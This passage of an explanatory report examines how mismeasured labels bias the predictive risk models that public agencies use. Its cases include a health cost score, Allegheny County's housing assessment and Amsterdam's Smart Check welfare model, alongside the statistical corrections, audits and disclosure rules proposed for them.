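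They set β to 0.2 and γ to 0.4. If α is 0.30, the total is 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38. An analyst who wrongly assumes β is 0.4 will get the same total with an α of 0.22, so the model will fit the arrest records just as well. But in a neighbourhood with policing one standard deviation above average, it will predict crime 0.4 standard deviations above average instead of 0.2. In the simulation, a wrong β or γ made predictions less accurate, and a correct β was essential to avoid systematic errors between neighbourhoods.

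Mikhaeil and colleagues also tested the approach on real diabetes data from an American health survey that included blood tests. Earlier research had estimated that 16% of insured people with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 29% of uninsured people with diabetes. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. A measurement model that used the two percentages predicted risks close to the true rates. Its accuracy in classifying people rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the main benefit was more accurate risk estimates.

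If 71 of 1,000 uninsured people have a diagnosis and 29% of cases in that group are undiagnosed, the true number of cases is 100. An analyst who used the insured group's undiagnosed rate of 16% would estimate 85.

Sometimes an auditor can compare two groups without knowing either recording rate. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, assume that there are no false records, that each group has a single recording rate, and that people with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups. Here are the two areas from the earlier example again, where A had more neglect but B had more records. Suppose that teachers have raised concerns about some of the households:

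| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households with a teacher's concern | 30% | 10% |
| Recorded neglect, with a concern | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Recorded neglect, without a concern | 1.2% | 2.4% |

B's recorded rate is twice A's in both rows. If similar households have similar risks, B must be recording twice as large a share of its cases as A. Applying A's recorded rates to both areas gives 3.0% for A and 0.1 × 7.2% + 0.9 × 1.2% = 1.8% for B. A's rate of neglect is therefore 1.67 times B's, which is the correct ratio, although the true rates remain unknown.

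But the table would look the same if both areas recorded cases equally well and B's households really were twice as dangerous. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking whether a more flexible model fits the records better, which would mean an assumption is wrong. That check would not reveal a problem here, because B's rate is exactly double in both rows.

Instruments can provide independent evidence for some kinds of record, but not for records of neglect, which no sensor can measure. Vishnubhatla and colleagues use sensor readings to help correct counties' reports of disaster losses. They look for places where the readings suggest similar damage but the reported losses differ, and attribute the difference to reporting. This works only if the readings don't depend on how thoroughly a county collects its data.

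### Bounds when the recording rate is unknown

An auditor who can't defend a single recording rate may be able to defend a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive limits on a true rate for AI models that label text, and the same formula works for any yes-or-no record. If m is the recorded rate, s_min the lowest believable recording rate and f_max the highest believable false-record rate, the true rate p satisfies:

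(m − f_max)/(1 − f_max) ≤ p ≤ m/s_min

If areas A and B each record at least 25% of neglect cases and wrongly record neglect in at most 1% of other households, neglect affects between 2.0% and 12.0% of households in A and between 2.6% and 14.4% in B. These ranges overlap too much to rank the areas. Suppose a survey then suggests that A records 25–35% of its cases and B records 50–70%, with no false records in either area. The ranges narrow to 8.6–12.0% for A and 5.1–7.2% for B, so neglect is more common in A.

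Chen and colleagues also prove that without outside information about the errors, any true rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with the same records. Every test described here therefore needs information from outside the field, such as a supervisor's explanation, a hospital record or a survey. Asking several language models to reread the case files and vote wouldn't solve this problem, because they may all make the same mistakes.

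*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that bounds for missing outcomes widen in proportion to the share missing. In the earlier bail example, the judge released 20 of 100 defendants, and two of those 20 missed court. Nobody knows what the other 80 would have done, so the share of all 100 who would miss court if released is between 2% and 82%.

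Police stop records are harder to test because they leave out people whom officers saw but didn't stop. Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians, stop 200 and 50 of them, and use force in 10% of stops in each group. The records show no racial difference in the rate of force, yet police used force on 20 Black pedestrians and five white ones. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, calculate bounds for the effect of race in such cases. They explain in their *Corrigendum* that the method needs a figure for racial bias in the decision to stop someone, which they took from a separate analysis. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) added external data to New York's stop records and found that ignoring people who weren't stopped might understate the effect of race on the risk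 of police violence by a factor of ten or more.

Differences between officers can also help to estimate who was at risk of arrest, not just who was arrested. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) compare officers in Chicago and Seattle who enforce the law more and less intensively. They find that Black civilians made up 56% of people arrested but about 49% of those at risk.

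### How large a random audit must be

A random audit, like CNAF's random checks of benefit files, replaces assumptions about the recording rate with evidence. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, an agency needs about this many cases:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

For an outcome that affects about 3% of households, a margin of error of one percentage point requires a sample of about 1,120 households. A margin of half a point requires about 4,470.

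Estimating the recording rate takes far more work, because only true cases provide information about it. If the rate is about 30%, estimating it to within five percentage points requires 323 true cases. To find that many, auditors would have to check about 3,230 households if 10% have a case, and about 32,300 if 1% do. If auditors check 300 households and find no cases, about 1% of households could still have one.

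An agency can save work by checking a larger share of the likely cases, as long as it records each household's chance of selection. If it checks half of the households where a teacher has raised a concern and one in 50 of the others, each case it finds in the first group counts as two and each in the second counts as 50. A few cases in the second group would change the estimate a lot.

Auditors should work without seeing the original code or the score, so that neither influences them. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) suggests an audit of this kind for the race that officers record. Someone other than the officer would judge race from the driving licence photos of a random sample of stopped drivers, and the police department would compare those judgments with the officers' records. This would test the race field but would miss drivers whom officers chose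 not to stop.

Even a random audit can miss things, as CNAF's inspectors may miss cash earnings. Rereading a child welfare file can't uncover harm that nobody wrote down, and visiting families at random is intrusive. An agency that wants to know what "case closed" means could instead telephone 1,000 families six months after closure. If 600 answer and 60 of those report serious new problems, the true share of families with such problems could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the other 400 have them. The agency would learn more by visiting a random 50 of those 400 than by telephoning another 1,000 families.

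## Changing the target, and who decides it

If the visits show that many children in "closed" cases are still in danger, an agency that trained a model to predict closure would need a different target or a way to limit the damage from the old one.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Sometimes a better label is already in the records. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used score that predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients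 with the same score.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. Changing the label achieved only part of that increase. In models the researchers trained themselves, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

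The score's manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new target reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

Relabelling was easy here because the health systems already recorded chronic conditions. Even under the new label, a man with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy. Other agencies may have no comparable records, or may find the better outcome too hard to predict, as may have happened with hospital harm in the Colorado child welfare trial.

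### Leaving out a field

An agency that has to keep its label can sometimes improve its predictions by giving the model less information, such as by leaving out location in the example of the two areas. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel work out when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, Z the field in question and X all the other fields. The analyst should leave Z out if:

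sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

Among people who are alike in every other field, Z may rise with the label but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. If so, and if the full model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out cannot increase the average squared error on the true outcome.

For example, take two neighbourhoods with the same mix of people. Half of the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence in any year, and the other half have a 10% chance. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second. Among people whom the police didn't arrest last year, the chances for this year are:

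| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Commits an offence | 37% | 44% |
| Police arrest them | 19% | 4% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where the police catch more people. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, would rate people with clean records in the heavily policed area as far riskier than those in the other area, although they are slightly less likely to offend. Without that input, it would give both groups the same score.

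An analyst can calculate only one of the two signs from the records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. Leaving out the place of arrest helped if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than otherwise similar people, and hurt if they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. A sample with the true outcome could settle the question, even if it was too small to train a model.

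Their test on health data used a synthetic copy of the records from the cost study, but it didn't need a simulated outcome. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 fields and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the model with fewer fields selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

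Deleting fields requires almost no resources, but an agency shouldn't do it at random. If the label's errors are noise unrelated to any of the fields, extra information generally helps.

### Letting experts choose the inputs

Case files contain a lot of text, which modern models usually turn into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it. Nobody can find "neighbourhood" in such a list and delete it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes starting instead with a list of criteria that experts consider relevant.

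They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average, and trained models to predict it.

A model could predict an applicant's gender almost perfectly from an ordinary embedding, with an AUC of 99.6%. At the highest level of bias, an admissions model using that embedding would have admitted almost no women if the programme took the top 20%. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues didn't fully hide gender, which a model could still predict with an AUC of about 81%.

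For the alternative approach, admissions staff helped draw up 396 criteria, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scored every application on each. Models trained on these criterion scores showed virtually no gender bias. At every level of bias, they chose the best applicants as measured by the original scores. Adding the ordinary embedding made the model better at predicting the biased label but worse at predicting the original score.

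The experiment suited the method because the injected bias depended only on gender, and the officers had based their original scores almost entirely on things the criteria covered. In a public agency, the bias may affect a criterion that experts consider legitimate. For example, a child welfare worker would probably want to include earlier referrals, but a family with suspicious neighbours gets referred more often. Islev and colleagues acknowledge that a biased label can still give legitimate criteria the wrong weights. Drawing up the list of criteria also took a lot of work with admissions staff, including watching how they evaluated applications.

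### Adding more proxies

Allegheny County uses several labels at once to decide which homeless people get long-term housing. In 2019 the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households but had only about 800 places, according to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). In 2020 it replaced an intrusive questionnaire with a model that gives each household a score from 1 to 10.

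The first version combined predictions of three events in the next year: a jail booking, a mental health inpatient stay and at least four emergency room visits. None of them is homelessness. The county added a prediction of that in August 2025 and gave it half the weight. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) compares the two versions:

| Event within a year | Weight now | Share of people assessed | AUC, old version | AUC, new version |
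|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter stay or contact with street outreach | 1/2 | 32% | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 1/6 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 1/6 | 16% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Mental health inpatient stay | 1/6 | 12% | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The old version was therefore only slightly better than guessing at identifying people who would become homeless again. The new version improved on this with little loss elsewhere. As an outside check, the county also compared death rates among people scoring 8 to 10. These were 4.5% under the old version and 4.4% under the new one, so the two versions were almost equally good at identifying people at risk of dying.

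The developers also accounted for the effect of the housing itself. The score is meant to estimate what will happen to someone who stays unhoused, so they trained the new models only on people who hadn't received a place, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who had.

But the new target changed who gets priority. Among single people with the top score, the share of women fell from 30% to 23%. The county attributes this to a real difference in risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women in its data were homeless again within a year. However, the label counts only shelter stays and contact with outreach workers. A woman who sleeps on a friend's sofa because she is afraid of shelters counts as housed. If women do this more than men, part of the difference comes from how homelessness is recorded.

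Adding proxies doesn't remove the dependence on past contact with services, because all four events are contacts with a service or a jail. Two of them are visible only for people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. During the pandemic, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) warned that jail bookings and emergency visits had fallen, so fields based on recent contact would have lower values than when the developers built the models, even though people hadn't become less vulnerable.

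Averaging does cancel errors that are unrelated to each other. Suppose k proxies have equal weight and errors of equal variance σ², and r is the correlation between any two of the errors. The variance of the average error is:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If four proxies have unrelated errors, the error variance of their average is a quarter of the variance for one proxy. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.5, it is 62.5%, and adding more proxies cannot bring it below 50%. The errors are probably related, because someone who avoids hospitals, shelters and outreach workers will look safer on most of the county's measures.

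The county gives a survey to people who are too new to its records, by its estimate about 5% of cases. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found that white clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take the survey, largely because the county had less data on them. The system used whichever score was higher. White clients who took the survey were much more likely to get services than Black clients who took it, while there was no evidence of a racial gap among people assessed only from records. Part of the gap among survey takers came from other rules, such as priority for veterans and the chronically homeless.

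Even a perfect measure of need would not settle how to allocate limited places. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare serving the highest-ranked group first with giving each group a fixed share. They used shelter figures from a large North American city, where refugees were more likely than non-refugees to be in families. If the city housed only 5% of people and put families first, a refugee would be 26% more likely to get a place than a non-refugee. If 70% of places went to families and 30% to single adults, the difference would be 13%. Fixed shares would also turn away some families whom the city considers more vulnerable. The model is simplified, but the same choice arises wherever there are too few places.

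### Amsterdam's attempt to spread the errors fairly

Amsterdam kept its label and tried to stop the errors from falling on particular groups. Its Smart Check model screened welfare applications for ones that deserved an investigation, a job caseworkers had previously done. The model used 15 fields, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data.

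The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently.

In a first test on past applications, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure:

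| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations hurt people.

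It did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applications as worth investigating, and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have 50. The remaining 40 non-Western cases then count as 1.25 each and the remaining 60 Western cases as 0.83, which brings those to 50 per group as well. The model then learns the same average rate for both groups, whether the original gap came from prejudiced staff or from real differences in the applications.

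Most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared on the test data. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of this could be chance, given the small number of applications.

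Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, while the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve one than the ones caseworkers had picked. The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias test was inconclusive. According to the journalists, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Their plausible explanation for the extra investigations is that the city set the threshold too low for real applications because so many of the training cases were labelled positive.

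Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the estimated cost as €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Even if the correction had worked, it would have equalised errors measured against staff opinions about which applications deserved investigation.

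### Who should choose?

Amsterdam consulted more people than most cities do. Its data protection officer and Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other fields but kept the target. City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

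Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that such choices are policymaking, even when an agency treats them as part of buying software. They want agencies to make these choices as they should make other policy, with expertise, public participation and stated reasons. The Participation Council had a say in the inputs, but under this approach the city would also have had to explain why it wanted to predict which applications deserved an investigation.

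Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't look instead for people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. This target would be harder to model from welfare files, because people who never apply don't appear in them, but an agency could search tax or population records.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2022), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions on the prediction. They examined eight important examples and found the same faults in each, including that the recorded target differs from what decision-makers care about, that a good prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision, and that people have little chance to contest the result. They argue that redesign can't easily fix these faults, and that developers should have to show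 that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

One reply is that staff working without a model also follow objectives nobody has chosen openly. When Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that stopping the model was also a decision to return to a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare system but has postponed it several times.

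This reply is a good reason to test caseworkers as carefully as models, but it doesn't show that a model would be better. A model with a faulty target repeats the same mistake on every application, while caseworkers differ. But a city can measure a model's errors before using it, and can switch it off. The fall in children's injuries in the Colorado trial is evidence against a complete ban, but testing a tool before full use, as that county did, fits the demand for evidence.

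### What the law makes agencies disclose

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of the target. It treats many systems used for public benefits, policing and courts as high-risk. Their developers must document what they assume the data measure, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

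Regulators can demand this documentation, but the public has no general right to read it. The Act requires a shorter description in its public database, and entries about policing go into a section the public can't see. Since February 2025 the Act has banned using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban covers part of what Wang and colleagues object to, but not risk scores for benefit claims.

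The Netherlands already has a public register of government algorithms, the Algorithm Register, but its entries can omit where a model's label came from. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check, lists the kinds of data the model used, the impact assessments and the staff who check its advice. It mentions that the city trained the model on historical data, but not that the label came from staff members' judgments in past investigations. The entry marks the model as out of use, yet still presents it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

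Britain requires central government departments, but not local councils or police forces, to publish records of many of the algorithmic tools they use. The standard form has fields for a tool's purpose, data and performance, and for the alternatives the department considered. It has no field specifically for why the department chose one recorded outcome over another.

A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 told US federal agencies to assess high-impact AI systems before using them, and to include in that assessment whether the data suit the purpose. It doesn't cover a county that screens calls about children or a city that decides where to send patrols.

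Regulators can also act under older laws. Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model that selected people for benefit fraud investigations after the data protection authority intervened, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports. Such cases usually begin after a system is in use.

None of these rules requires an agency to publish the exact field it predicts and justify choosing it over the alternatives. Doing so wouldn't take much space. For another of its tools, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services publishes a table that lists each target, how common it is and what it stands in for. A jail booking, for instance, stands in for a negative interaction with the criminal justice system. A reader can then point out that a person may have a terrible encounter with the police and never go to jail.
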